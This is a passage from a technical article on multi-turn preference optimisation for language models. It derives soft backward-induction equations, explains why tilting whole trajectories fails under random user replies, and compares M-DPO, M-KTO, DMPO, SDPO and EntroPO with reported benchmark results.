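These equations are much older than chat models. Xiong and colleagues trace them to work on entropy-regularised control, which rewards a policy for staying random. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived the recursion, with a soft maximum over actions and an ordinary average over next states, to infer people's goals from observed behaviour. They noted that replacing the soft maximum with a plain one gives Bellman's 1957 method for optimal control. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal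 Entropy*, Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis, sets out the approach. Their version differs only slightly, in having no reference policy. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that a preference for some actions over others can be folded into the reward. Here that means adding $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)$ to the reward for each turn and giving the policy a bonus for randomness.

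A Q-value in these equations has already paid for later penalties. Zhang warns that the exponential of an ordinary Q-value, which leaves those penalties out, does not in general give the best policy. Neither does the expected outcome of continuing with the policy that collected the data. The subscription example at $\beta=1$ gives three different answers:

| Score used for the question | Score | Probability of asking |
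|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if the reference policy continues | 0.800 | 45.0% |
| Expected utility if exact steps always follow | 1.600 | 64.6% |
| Soft Q-value | 1.147 | 53.7% |

This matters for anyone who scores intermediate steps by having a model finish the interaction many times and averaging the results, as some developers do for mathematical reasoning. If the reference policy finishes the conversation, the average converges to 0.8, which would make the assistant ask too rarely. The learner can still get the soft Q-value from the same simulated conversations by combining them differently. For each user reply, it averages $e^{u/\beta}$ over the model's possible follow-ups, takes the logarithm and multiplies by $\beta$. It then takes a plain average over the user's replies, because the model doesn't choose those.

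### Why the policy may not reweight the user's replies

The single-reply formula suggests a shortcut that ignores this distinction. It treats the whole trajectory as one long reply and multiplies its reference probability by the exponential of its utility:

$$\tilde P(\tau)=\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{u(\tau)/\beta}}{\tilde Z(x)}.$$

Here $\tilde Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all trajectories from the prompt add up to one. The model would then take each turn with the probability this *tilted* distribution gives it, but the resulting policy is wrong when the user's replies are random.

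Suppose a model can answer immediately, with utility 1, or ask a question. If it asks, the user's reply leads to utility 4 with probability 0.25 and utility 0 otherwise, and the model makes no further choices. The reference policy answers 80% of the time and asks 20% of the time.

The model has no choices left after asking the question, so in backward induction each outcome is worth its utility and the question has a Q-value of $0.25\times4=1$. Answering also has a Q-value of 1. Changing the model's behaviour would therefore incur a penalty without raising expected utility, so the best policy keeps asking 20% of the time at every value of $\beta$.

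Tilting at $\beta=1$ gives something else:

| Trajectory | Reference probability | Multiplied by $e^{u}$ | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.80 | 2.175 | 43.0% |
| Question, good outcome | 0.05 | 2.730 | 54.0% |
| Question, bad outcome | 0.15 | 0.150 | 3.0% |

In the tilted distribution, the model asks a question 57% of the time, and 95% of those questions turn out well. But the model controls whether it asks, not how users respond. If it asks real users questions at the same 57% rate, still only a quarter of those questions turn out well.

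| | Probability of asking | Good outcomes after a question | Expected utility | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 20% | 25% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Tilted distribution, if users went along with it | 57% | 95% | 2.59 | 0.97 | 1.62 |
| Tilted policy with real users | 57% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The middle row includes a penalty of 0.64 for changing how users behave, on top of the 0.33 for changing how the model behaves. Levine describes the mistake in tilting as assuming that the agent can alter the dynamics of its environment, with a penalty that depends on how far it departs from the true ones. *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, a 2018 paper on learning rewards from examples of success, says that the next state in the tilted distribution will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

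The error enters at a single step of the recursion. Tilting replaces the plain average over the user's replies with another soft maximum:

$$\tilde Q_h(s,a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{o\sim T_h(\cdot|s,a)}\big[e^{\tilde V_{h+1}(s,a,o)/\beta}\big].$$

By Jensen's inequality, this is never lower than the plain average, and is strictly higher whenever the next value varies. In the example, the question's value is 2.67 instead of 1. For large $\beta$, the excess is roughly the variance of the next value divided by $2\beta$, so tilting adds a bonus for unpredictability. As $\beta$ shrinks, the bonus grows until only the best outcome counts. At $\beta=0.5$, the tilted policy already asks 96% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artefact of the inference method, and Levine notes that it can lead an agent to take extreme risks for a small chance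 of a high reward.

In the answer-or-ask example, extra questions only increase the model's penalty. If the good outcome is worth 3 instead of 4, they also reduce its expected utility. Asking is then worth 0.75, less than answering, so the best policy at $\beta=1$ reduces the share of questions from 20% to 16%. The tilted policy raises it to 35%, and its expected utility is 0.913, below the untrained reference's 0.950.

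Zhang reduces the problem to a case with no decisions, in which the model has one possible action and a fair coin then decides whether the utility is 1 or 0. Every policy is worth 0.5, but the tilting formula at $\beta=1$ gives 0.620. This was the best score in the earlier example, where a model chose between two replies with utilities 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities. The formula is correct only when the model makes the choice. The trajectories, probabilities and utilities are the same in both cases, so the learner also has to know whether the model or the environment produced each part of the trajectory.

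A 2008 method by Ziebart and colleagues for inferring goals from behaviour made the same error. It assigned probabilities to whole trajectories and, when outcomes were random, summed over future states afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that an agent doesn't know a future state until after it has acted, so future states cannot influence earlier actions. They replaced the usual measure of randomness with *causal entropy*, in which each action depends only on the states revealed so far. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), this removed the credit that the earlier method gave for randomness in the environment.

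Levine gives a second way to see the correction. Among all the distributions over trajectories that keep the true transitions, the best policy produces the one closest to the tilted distribution, as measured by KL divergence. In symbols, for a given prompt,

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log\tilde Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\pi\,\|\,\tilde P\big).$$

In the answer-or-ask example, $\log\tilde Z$ is 1.62. The policy that asks 20% of the time has a distance of 0.62 from the tilted distribution, so its objective is $1.62 - 0.62 = 1.00$. The policy that matches the tilted distribution's first turn is further away, at 0.95, because it then gets many bad outcomes to which the tilted distribution gives almost no probability.

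### When the two answers agree

If transitions are deterministic, the average over replies has a single term, and $Q_h(s_h,a_h)=V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$. Multiply the best policy's probabilities along a trajectory:

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi^*(a_h|s_h)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h|s_h)\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[Q_h(s_h,a_h)-V_h(s_h)\big]\Big).$$

Each Q-value cancels against the value of the following state. Only the last Q-value, which is the utility, and the value of the prompt survive:

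$$P_{\pi^*}(\tau)=P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{(u(\tau)-V_1(x))/\beta}.$$

This is the tilted distribution, with $V_1(x)=\beta\log\tilde Z(x)$. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) contains the same cancellation for policies with an entropy bonus. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the matching result for Ziebart's methods, which is that the causal version reduces to the trajectory version when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed.

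Tilting becomes correct in the answer-or-ask example if the user always gives the same reply to the question and the model then chooses between two follow-ups. The reference chooses the follow-up with utility 4 a quarter of the time and the one with utility 0 otherwise. The table of trajectories is the same as before, but backward induction now gives the state after the question a value of 2.67, because the model can favor the better follow-up. The best policy asks 57% of the time and then picks the better follow-up 95% of the time.

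In the general case, define the luck in a trajectory as the amount by which the user's replies raised the value of the conversation above what the model's turns led one to expect:

$$L(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-Q_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

Repeating the multiplication without assuming determinism gives

$$P_{\pi^*}(\tau)=P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{(u(\tau)-V_1(x)-L(\tau))/\beta}.$$

The best policy reweights each trajectory by its utility minus the part due to luck. In the original example, the trajectory with a question and a good outcome has utility 4, of which 3 is due to luck. The remaining 1 equals the prompt's value, so the trajectory keeps its reference probability of 0.05.

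Determinism guarantees that the luck term $L$ is zero, but it isn't necessary. Users may word their answers in many ways, and a search engine may return its results in a different order, but $L$ stays at zero and tilting does no harm as long as every possible next state has the same value. The harm depends on how much the value of the conversation varies with the reply. It doesn't vary when a Python interpreter returns a fixed output, but it varies a great deal when a user may or may not leave. In the subscription example, the tilted distribution gives the user only a 6% chance of leaving after the question, compared with the true 20%. Multi-turn DPO, the loss that Xiong and colleagues derive for comparing trajectories, omits $L$, so its derivation holds only when $L$ is zero.

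### Fixed and moving references

The analysis so far takes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as given. In online training, the learner solves a problem of this kind in each round with new comparisons, and it can choose the reference each time. Xiong and colleagues describe a *fixed* reference, which is the supervised model in every round, and a *moving* reference, which is the policy from the previous round.

With a fixed reference and a correctly learned utility, every round has the same target policy, the $\pi^*$ of the equations above. New data can improve the estimate of $\pi^*$, but they do not change how far $\pi^*$ can be from the reference. If utilities lie between 0 and $R$, so do all Q-values and values, and no turn can be more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the reference. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is about 22,000.

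With a moving reference, the changes accumulate from round to round, and the backward-induction equations show exactly how fast. Start from $\pi_0$ and solve $T$ rounds in full, with the same utility and the same $\beta$. Write $\bar Q$ and $\bar V$ for the sums over rounds of the soft Q-values and values. Multiplying the $T$ updates together gives

$$\pi_T(a|s)=\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{(\bar Q(s,a)-\bar V(s))/\beta}.$$

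At the last turn, $\bar Q$ equals $T\,u$. At earlier turns, $\bar Q$ is the expectation of the next $\bar V$, because expectation is linear. Since the probabilities sum to one, $\bar V$ is the soft value of $\bar Q$ under $\pi_0$. These are the equations for a fixed reference $\pi_0$ and utility $T\,u$. Multiplying the utility by $T$ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty weight by $T$. So $T$ rounds with a moving reference and weight $\beta$ lead to the same policy as a fixed reference with weight $\beta/T$, whether or not transitions are random.

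For the subscription example with $\beta=1$, the result is:

| Rounds with a moving reference | Equivalent weight with a fixed reference | Probability of asking | Probability of exact steps after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 53.7% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

As the rounds continue, the equivalent weight approaches zero and the policy approaches the one with the highest expected utility, so a moving reference removes the penalty in the limit. The weight $\beta$ then affects how fast training converges but not which policy it converges to, and $1/\beta$ acts as the step size $\eta$. Optimisation theorists call this procedure *mirror descent*. In practice, a round usually ends before the learner has fully solved its problem, so the penalty fades more slowly than the formula implies.

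A moving reference cannot make a turn possible if $\pi_0$ gives it zero probability, since every update multiplies the old probability by a finite number. Very unlikely turns are a practical problem with either choice of reference, because the learner has to sample a turn before it can reinforce it. For the penalised objective, Yuan and Xie cite a 2025 result by Foster and colleagues that the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy can grow in proportion to the smaller of $e^{R/\beta}$ and the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of a reply.

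A moving reference also compounds the tilting error. Suppose the learner in the answer-or-ask example tilts at $\beta=1$ and uses each new policy as the next reference. It asks 57% of the time after one round, 88% after two and 97% after three. If the good outcome is worth 3, it asks 35%, 53% and 71% of the time, and the policy moves towards always asking, which is the worse decision, whereas correct backward induction would move it towards never asking.

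The choice between a fixed and a moving reference depends on how far the developer trusts the utility. For mathematics problems with known answers, a program can check the result, so a policy that scores higher solves more problems. Xiong and colleagues cite this as a reason to drop the penalty there, and a moving reference did better on their in-domain tests. For open-ended chat, the learned utility is less reliable far from the original reference, which is a reason to keep that reference fixed. Xiong and colleagues add that a stronger penalty helps a model keep abilities that the training tasks do not use.

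Zhang extends the moving reference by penalising departures from whichever copy of the model generated the data. This suits asynchronous training, but it means several references apply at once. For complete responses, Zhang proves that two different copies always have different Gibbs policies as their targets, given the same utility and the same $\beta$. A learner that trains on episodes from several copies therefore ends up with a compromise between their targets, which depends on how much of the data came from each copy.

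## Training directly on compared trajectories

For a single reply, DPO can learn from comparisons without a reward model, because the formula for the best policy also gives the difference in utility between two replies. The same approach works for whole trajectories, but if the user's or tool's responses are random, they add a term that the policy's probabilities do not contain. Xiong and colleagues derived the resulting method, multi-turn DPO (M-DPO), and tested it on models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter.

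### Writing the utility in terms of the policy

The best policy multiplies each trajectory's reference probability by $e^{(u(\tau)-V_1(x)-L(\tau))/\beta}$, where the luck $L(\tau)$ is the amount by which the user's replies raised the value of the conversation above its expectation. Write $\rho_\pi(\tau)$ for the sum of a policy's log-ratios over its own turns. Taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives

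$$u(\tau) = \beta\rho_{\pi^*}(\tau) + V_1(x) + L(\tau).$$

For the subscription example at $\beta=1$, the parts are:

| Trajectory | Utility | Log-ratios times β | Starting value | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions at once | 1 | −0.076 | 1.076 | 0 |
| Question, user names the service, exact steps | 2 | 0.637 | 1.076 | 0.287 |
| Question, user names the service, vague reply | 0 | −1.363 | 1.076 | 0.287 |
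| Question, user leaves | 0 | 0.071 | 1.076 | −1.147 |

The last two trajectories have the same utility for different reasons. In one the assistant wasted a good opportunity, and in the other the user left after a reasonable question.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in utility between two trajectories. If both start from the same prompt, the starting value $V_1(x)$ cancels, but the difference in luck remains. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next state's value. It is exactly zero when transitions are deterministic, and the policy can then learn by minimising

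$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\pi(\tau_w)-\rho_\pi(\tau_l)\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where $\tau_w$ is the winning trajectory and $\tau_l$ the losing one. Anyone working from the original paper should note two slips: some intermediate equations lack the factor $\beta$, and the printed loss subtracts the winner from the loser, which would train the model towards the worse trajectory.

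The two trajectories can have different numbers of turns because the values of the intermediate states cancel within each trajectory. In *2D-DPO* (2024), the same cancellation occurs across the tokens of a single reply.

### Masking what the model did not write

A transcript includes the interpreter's output, but the policy doesn't control how the interpreter responds to a given program. The output's probability is the same under the policy and the reference, so it cancels from the ratio, and the output tokens should not contribute to the loss. Xiong and colleagues exclude these tokens by *masking* them, which means giving them a label that makes the training software skip them when it computes the loss. The output stays in the model's context for later turns.

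Without the mask, the log-ratio includes the probability the language model assigns to the output. Training can then reduce the loss by making the model better at predicting outputs in winning trajectories and worse in losing ones, which does not help it choose better turns. Xiong and colleagues add that badly written code often produces long, strange error messages, and that learning to predict them can damage the model's reasoning.

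The unmasked method has been called single-turn DPO because it treats the whole transcript as one reply. "Unmasked DPO" is a clearer name, since ordinary single-turn training judges only the next reply.

### Labels that do not come in pairs

Sometimes a developer knows only whether each trajectory succeeded and has no matching failure for the same prompt. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a 2024 method by Ethayarajh and colleagues, learns from such separate labels. Xiong and colleagues adapted it to trajectories as M-KTO. With equal weights for both kinds of label, the loss is

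$$1-\sigma\big(\beta[\rho_\pi(\tau)-z_0]\big)\ \text{for a success},\qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta[z_0-\rho_\pi(\tau)]\big)\ \text{for a failure}.$$

Here $z_0$ is the average of $\rho_\pi$ over trajectories that the current policy generates, which is that policy's KL divergence from the reference. (The printed formula applies $\beta$ twice.) Training raises the log-ratio of successful trajectories relative to this baseline and lowers that of failed ones.

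Without pairs, the starting value no longer cancels. This value is high for an easy prompt and low for a hard one, whereas $z_0$ is the same for all prompts. M-KTO is therefore a looser approximation than M-DPO, even when transitions are deterministic.

### When the user's reply is random

In the answer-or-ask example, answering has utility 1. Asking has utility 4 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, so its average utility is also 1. The reference policy and the best policy both ask 20% of the time.

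Suppose M-DPO receives unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A question with a good outcome beats an answer with probability $\sigma(3)$, and a question with a bad outcome does so with probability $\sigma(-1)$. Overall, asking wins with probability

$$0.25\,\sigma(3)+0.75\,\sigma(-1)=0.440.$$

The model's only decision is whether to ask, so its log-ratio is the same after a good outcome as after a bad one. Minimizing the loss can therefore fit only the overall win rate, which sets $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios to $\log(0.440/0.560)=-0.242$, when it should be zero. At $\beta=1$, the trained policy asks 16.4% of the time.

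Unmasked DPO errs in the opposite direction. If the reference model predicts users' replies accurately, unmasked DPO learns the tilted distribution over whole transcripts, in which the user nearly always responds well. The resulting policy asks 57% of the time.

| Method, with unlimited comparisons at β = 1 | Probability of asking |
|---|---|
| Best policy | 20.0% |
| M-DPO | 16.4% |
| Unmasked DPO | 57.0% |

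M-DPO trains the policy to ask too rarely because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, so a rare, very large gain counts for less than it should. Even if the good outcome were worth a million, asking would win at most 45.2% of comparisons, and M-DPO would still make the policy ask less often. If the good outcome were worth 8, the best policy would ask 40.5% of the time, while one trained with M-DPO would ask 17.1%.

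The error reverses when the less likely outcome is very bad. Suppose asking leads to utility 2 with probability 0.75 and to −2 otherwise. The average utility of asking is still 1, but asking wins 56.0% of comparisons, so M-DPO raises the share of questions to 24.1%. The bias is small when the utilities are close together, because the logistic function is nearly linear over a short range.

Gao and colleagues raise a related objection to using DPO for chat. An earlier analysis concluded that a model trained with DPO learns Q-values, but they point out that the derivation relies on deterministic transitions.

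The bias also depends on what raters judge. Under the regret model that Hejna and colleagues used, raters' choices depend on the summed advantages of the turns, which equal $\beta$ times the log-ratios, so there is no luck term. Such raters would prefer asking in half of the comparisons, and M-DPO would correctly learn to ask 20% of the time.

Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference in simulations with random outcomes. They changed their delivery grid so that entering a risky square gave a high or a low reward with equal probability, and generated 3,000 preferences for each of ten grids. Rewards learned from regret-based preferences led to near-optimal behaviour in every grid, under all four pairs of high and low rewards tested. Rewards learned from noisy preferences based on summed reward did as well under three of the pairs, but failed in all ten grids when the high reward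 was 1,000 and the low one −50. This is probably because a trajectory that gains 1,000 is preferred in almost every comparison, so how often it is preferred barely depends on the size of the gain.

For raters who judge outcomes, Xiong and colleagues propose adding the missing term back:

1. Train a separate network to predict the value $V_h(s)$ of each state, using the backward-induction equations.
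2. Estimate the luck in each trajectory by comparing the value of the state that occurred with the average value over other replies the user might have given.
3. Add the difference in luck, $L(\tau_w)-L(\tau_l)$, inside the logistic function as a margin.

With exact values, this works in the answer-or-ask example. The margins, 3 and −1, equal the true differences in utility, so the best fit leaves the policy at 20%. However, learning the values requires estimating the utility and modeling how users reply. DPO was attractive mainly because it avoided a reward model. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the method would be hard to distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning. They left it to future work, and there seems to be no published implementation.

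### The mathematics experiment

Python normally gives the same output for the same program, so Xiong and colleagues' main experiment comes close to meeting the condition for M-DPO. They began with four base models of seven to nine billion parameters and fine-tuned each on up to 510,000 worked solutions that use the interpreter. They then ran three iterations of preference training, with 20,000 prompts in each:

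1. The model made 30 attempts at each problem, with up to six rounds of reasoning and code in each attempt. To keep the attempts varied, an earlier version of the model wrote ten of them.
2. A program sorted the attempts by whether the final answer was correct. It discarded correct ones where the model had ignored an error in its code just before answering, since the model had probably memorised the answer.
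3. For each problem with both kinds of attempt, the researchers drew one success and one failure at random. This gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs.
4. They trained on the pairs for at most one pass and used the resulting model as the reference in the next iteration.

The tests were GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. Each cell below gives the percentage solved on GSM8K and then on MATH.

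| Base model | Fine-tuned only | Unmasked DPO | M-DPO | Unmasked KTO | M-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 80.6 / 49.0 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 80.2 / 48.6 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.3 / 46.3 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 85.4 / 52.9 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

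M-DPO beat unmasked DPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points. A GSM8K score has a standard error of about one point, so a single gap this size would be weak evidence, but masking helped in all eight DPO comparisons and all eight KTO comparisons. For Gemma-1.1, one iteration of M-DPO scored 81.5 and 49.1, about the same as the final unmasked model. M-DPO also beat further fine-tuning on correct attempts alone, which raised scores by at most two points, so failed attempts seem to contain useful information.

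Both columns of masked results come from models trained on one success and one failure per problem. So the experiment shows that M-KTO works almost as well as M-DPO on paired data, but it doesn't test M-KTO on unpaired data, which KTO was designed to handle.

The training also departs from the theory in how it labels pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, with utilities of 1 and 0, a correct attempt would beat an incorrect one 73.1% of the time. In training, the correct attempt always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, and $\beta$ no longer determines a finite optimum. How far the policy moves depends heavily on when training stops. The researchers tested the model on held-out problems every 50 steps and usually found the best version between steps 150 and 600.

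M-DPO increased the number of problems a model solves at least once in $n$ attempts (pass@$n$), but only for small $n$. Beyond 16 attempts, the trained models did about as well as the ones they started from. Preference training mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) found the same pattern when applying DPO to agents that use a logic solver. The fine-tuned and DPO versions of a four-billion-parameter model solved 7,213 of the same problems at least once. The DPO version solved 25 others and the fine-tuned version solved 8 others, but the DPO version was more consistent across repeated attempts.

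M-DPO can also make the winning trajectories less probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so both can fall as long as the loser's falls faster. Xiong and colleagues saw reasoning collapse after a few steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but not at rates of 2 to $4\times10^{-7}$. A common remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for assigning high probability to the winner. In their main setting, this raised the winners' probability but reduced the final scores from 83.9 and 51.2 to 81.7 and 49.5. The term did help a model that had received only 100 steps of fine-tuning, which after one iteration scored 61.0 and 30.1 with the term and 57.8 and 27.9 without it. The term therefore seems useful mainly when the model has not yet learned the task format.

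### Occupancy measures and unequal lengths

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, took a different route. They wanted a normalising constant that does not depend on the state, and a way to compare trajectories of different lengths. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in the *state-action occupancy* $d^\pi(s,a)$. This is the share of a policy's turns that consist of taking action $a$ in state $s$, with turn $t$ discounted by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. The objective is

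$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}[r(s,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big).$$

If a policy could produce any occupancy at all, the best one would be $d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}e^{r/\beta}/Z$, with a single constant $Z$ for every state. Each turn's reward would then contain the same term $\beta\log Z$. Longer trajectories would contain more copies of it, so Shi and colleagues assume that raters compare the discounted average reward per turn. The constant then appears once per trajectory and cancels. The transition probabilities cancel too, which leaves the M-DPO loss with a weight on each turn's log-ratio. Numbering the turns of a trajectory from 0 to $T-1$, the weight is

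$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

In a four-turn trajectory with $\gamma=0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the weights on all turns after the first approach 0. As it approaches 1, the weights approach 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so no value of $\gamma$ gives the equal weights of M-DPO.

The derivation has a serious flaw, because there may be no policy that produces its supposed optimum. Consider a conversation that always has two turns. The first turn has one option, with reward 0, and the second has two, with rewards 2 and 0, which the reference policy chooses equally often. With $\gamma$ close to 1, first and second turns each make up half of the reference policy's occupancy. Reweighting at $\beta=1$ gives 19% to first turns and 81% to second turns, but every conversation has exactly one of each. The formula therefore fails even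 when transitions are deterministic, a case where M-DPO's derivation is exact. Shi and colleagues concede that the optimum may be unreachable and describe their loss as a good approximation.

The assumption about raters is also questionable. Suppose two trajectories both succeed and earn a reward of 1 on the last turn, but one takes two turns and the other takes four. With $\gamma$ close to 1, their average rewards are about 0.5 and 0.25, so the model predicts that raters prefer the shorter one 56% of the time. Some raters may favor shorter trajectories, but a program that checks only the final result would not.

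Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on simulated online shopping, science experiments and household tasks. They used expert trajectories as the winners and the model's own attempts as the losers. When many of the losers contained repeated actions or meaningless text, DMPO scored higher than plain DPO in eight of ten comparisons and lower in the other two. On a scale from 0 to 1, its largest advantage was 0.025 and its largest deficit was 0.041. With cleaner losers, DMPO scored 0.701 on shopping and 0.724 on familiar science tasks, while an earlier DPO-based method scored 0.698 and 0.685.

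Giving later turns less weight seems to help when the late part of a losing trajectory is mostly noise. This practical explanation fits these results better than the theory does. Small values of $\gamma$ worked best when the losing trajectories were noisy, and larger values worked best when they were clean. Performance under plain DPO also fell quickly as the losing trajectories grew longer, while DMPO was less affected.

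Segment-level DPO (SDPO) removes such turns instead of reducing their weight. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, trained agents for SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two language models play characters with private goals in situations such as negotiations. They built each pair as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, reads a conversation in which the agent scored below 7 out of 10 on its goal, and picks out a turn where the agent went wrong.
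2. The agent produces five new conversations from just before that turn. The best one becomes the winner if it improves on the original.
3. GPT-4o selects the part of the winner that explains its higher score, and the researchers take a part of the same length from the loser.

Ma and colleagues adopt the occupancy objective and compare segments of equal length, so $Z$ cancels without averaging. Their loss sums the log-ratios in each segment with equal weights, which does not follow from their equations. The occupancy ratio at each turn includes the log-ratios of all earlier turns, so the weights in a segment with three agent turns should be 3, 2 and 1.

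Backward induction gives a better justification for the equal weights. Over a segment, $\beta$ times the summed log-ratios equals the change in value from the first state to the last, minus the part of that change due to chance in the transitions. Both segments start in the same state, so the starting value cancels. With deterministic transitions, the loss is therefore correct if the preference depends on the values of the segments' final states, even if the segments differ in length. SOTOPIA is not deterministic, so choosing the best of five continuations partly selects those in which the partner happened to cooperate.

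Ma and colleagues also argue that DMPO counts the discount twice. This objection seems mistaken, because the discount inside the occupancy measure cancels when DMPO takes the ratio of two occupancies. The remaining discount matches the one in the objective.

They compared several methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), applies the same loss as M-DPO to pairs of whole conversations. GPT-4o scored goal achievement out of 10.

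| Training | Playing against itself | Playing against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert conversations | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 |

These figures come from a single test run. ETO and DMPO trained on the same conversations and scored almost the same, so DMPO's weights and averaging gave no benefit here. Training on everything after the faulty turn in both conversations scored 8.19 in self-play, below SDPO's 8.56. The gain therefore seems to come from selecting a short, relevant segment, not just from starting both conversations in the same state.

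Segments of unequal length gave worse results than equal ones. Training collapsed when the losing segment was longer than the winning one, and the agent could no longer hold a conversation. A longer winning segment only lowered the agent's score. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the uncancelled $Z$. Another possible cause is that a longer losing segment contains more text whose probability the optimiser can reduce, and log-probabilities have no lower limit. Equal lengths may therefore be useful even if the theory does not require them.

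### Coding and tool-using agents

Programming tasks suit trajectory comparisons because tests can label the finished work and the environment is mostly deterministic. An agent can make many attempts at the same problem, but this helps only if the attempts differ. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, therefore add a bonus for randomness, with weight $\lambda$, to the usual objective. With deterministic transitions, the best policy satisfies

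$$P_{\pi^*}(\tau)\propto P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,e^{u(\tau)/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

The matching loss, EntroPO-DPO, replaces $\beta\rho_\pi(\tau)$ in M-DPO with

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[(\beta+\lambda)\log\pi(a_h|s_h)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h|s_h)\big].$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives M-DPO. Suppose two solutions are both correct, but the reference produces one ten times as often as the other. M-DPO's optimal policy keeps this ratio at 10 to 1. With Yu and colleagues' settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the ratio falls to 8.1 to 1, so the rarer solution appears more often. They present the bonus as a remedy for the loss of variety under DPO. In theory, though, M-DPO's optimum preserves the reference's ratio between equally good solutions, so any collapse must come from imperfect optimisation or limited data.

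EntroPO trains agents offline on attempts that tests have labelled as passing or failing. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model resolved 37.7% of issues before training and 43.8% after fine-tuning. EntroPO-DPO raised this to 49.8% and the matching KTO version to 51.6%. Making 16 attempts and choosing one with tests and a learned verifier brought the KTO version to 59.4%. The gains were smaller for a 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air model, which rose from 51.5% after fine-tuning to 53.5% with the KTO version. EntroPO-DPO beat M-DPO on the Qwen model, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Raising the sampling temperature alone did not give the same benefit.

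Results are weaker for small agents with little preference data. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied DMPO to a four-billion-parameter command-line agent. The agent made two attempts in each of 602 environments, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the two attempts passed different shares of the tests. On three versions of the Terminal Bench benchmark, the agent's success rate fell from 14.7% to 14.4% on one and rose from 4.8% to 6.1% and from 21.5% to 23.0% on the others. The 1.3-point gain is smaller than the 1.8-point margin reported for the fine-tuned agent's score before DMPO, so the evidence for an improvement is slight.

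Whole-trajectory comparisons treat every turn in a failed trajectory as bad. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that most of these turns can be correct, and that DPO then makes the correct ones less likely. Its method gives more weight to the critical mistakes and leaves the likelihood of the other turns almost unchanged.

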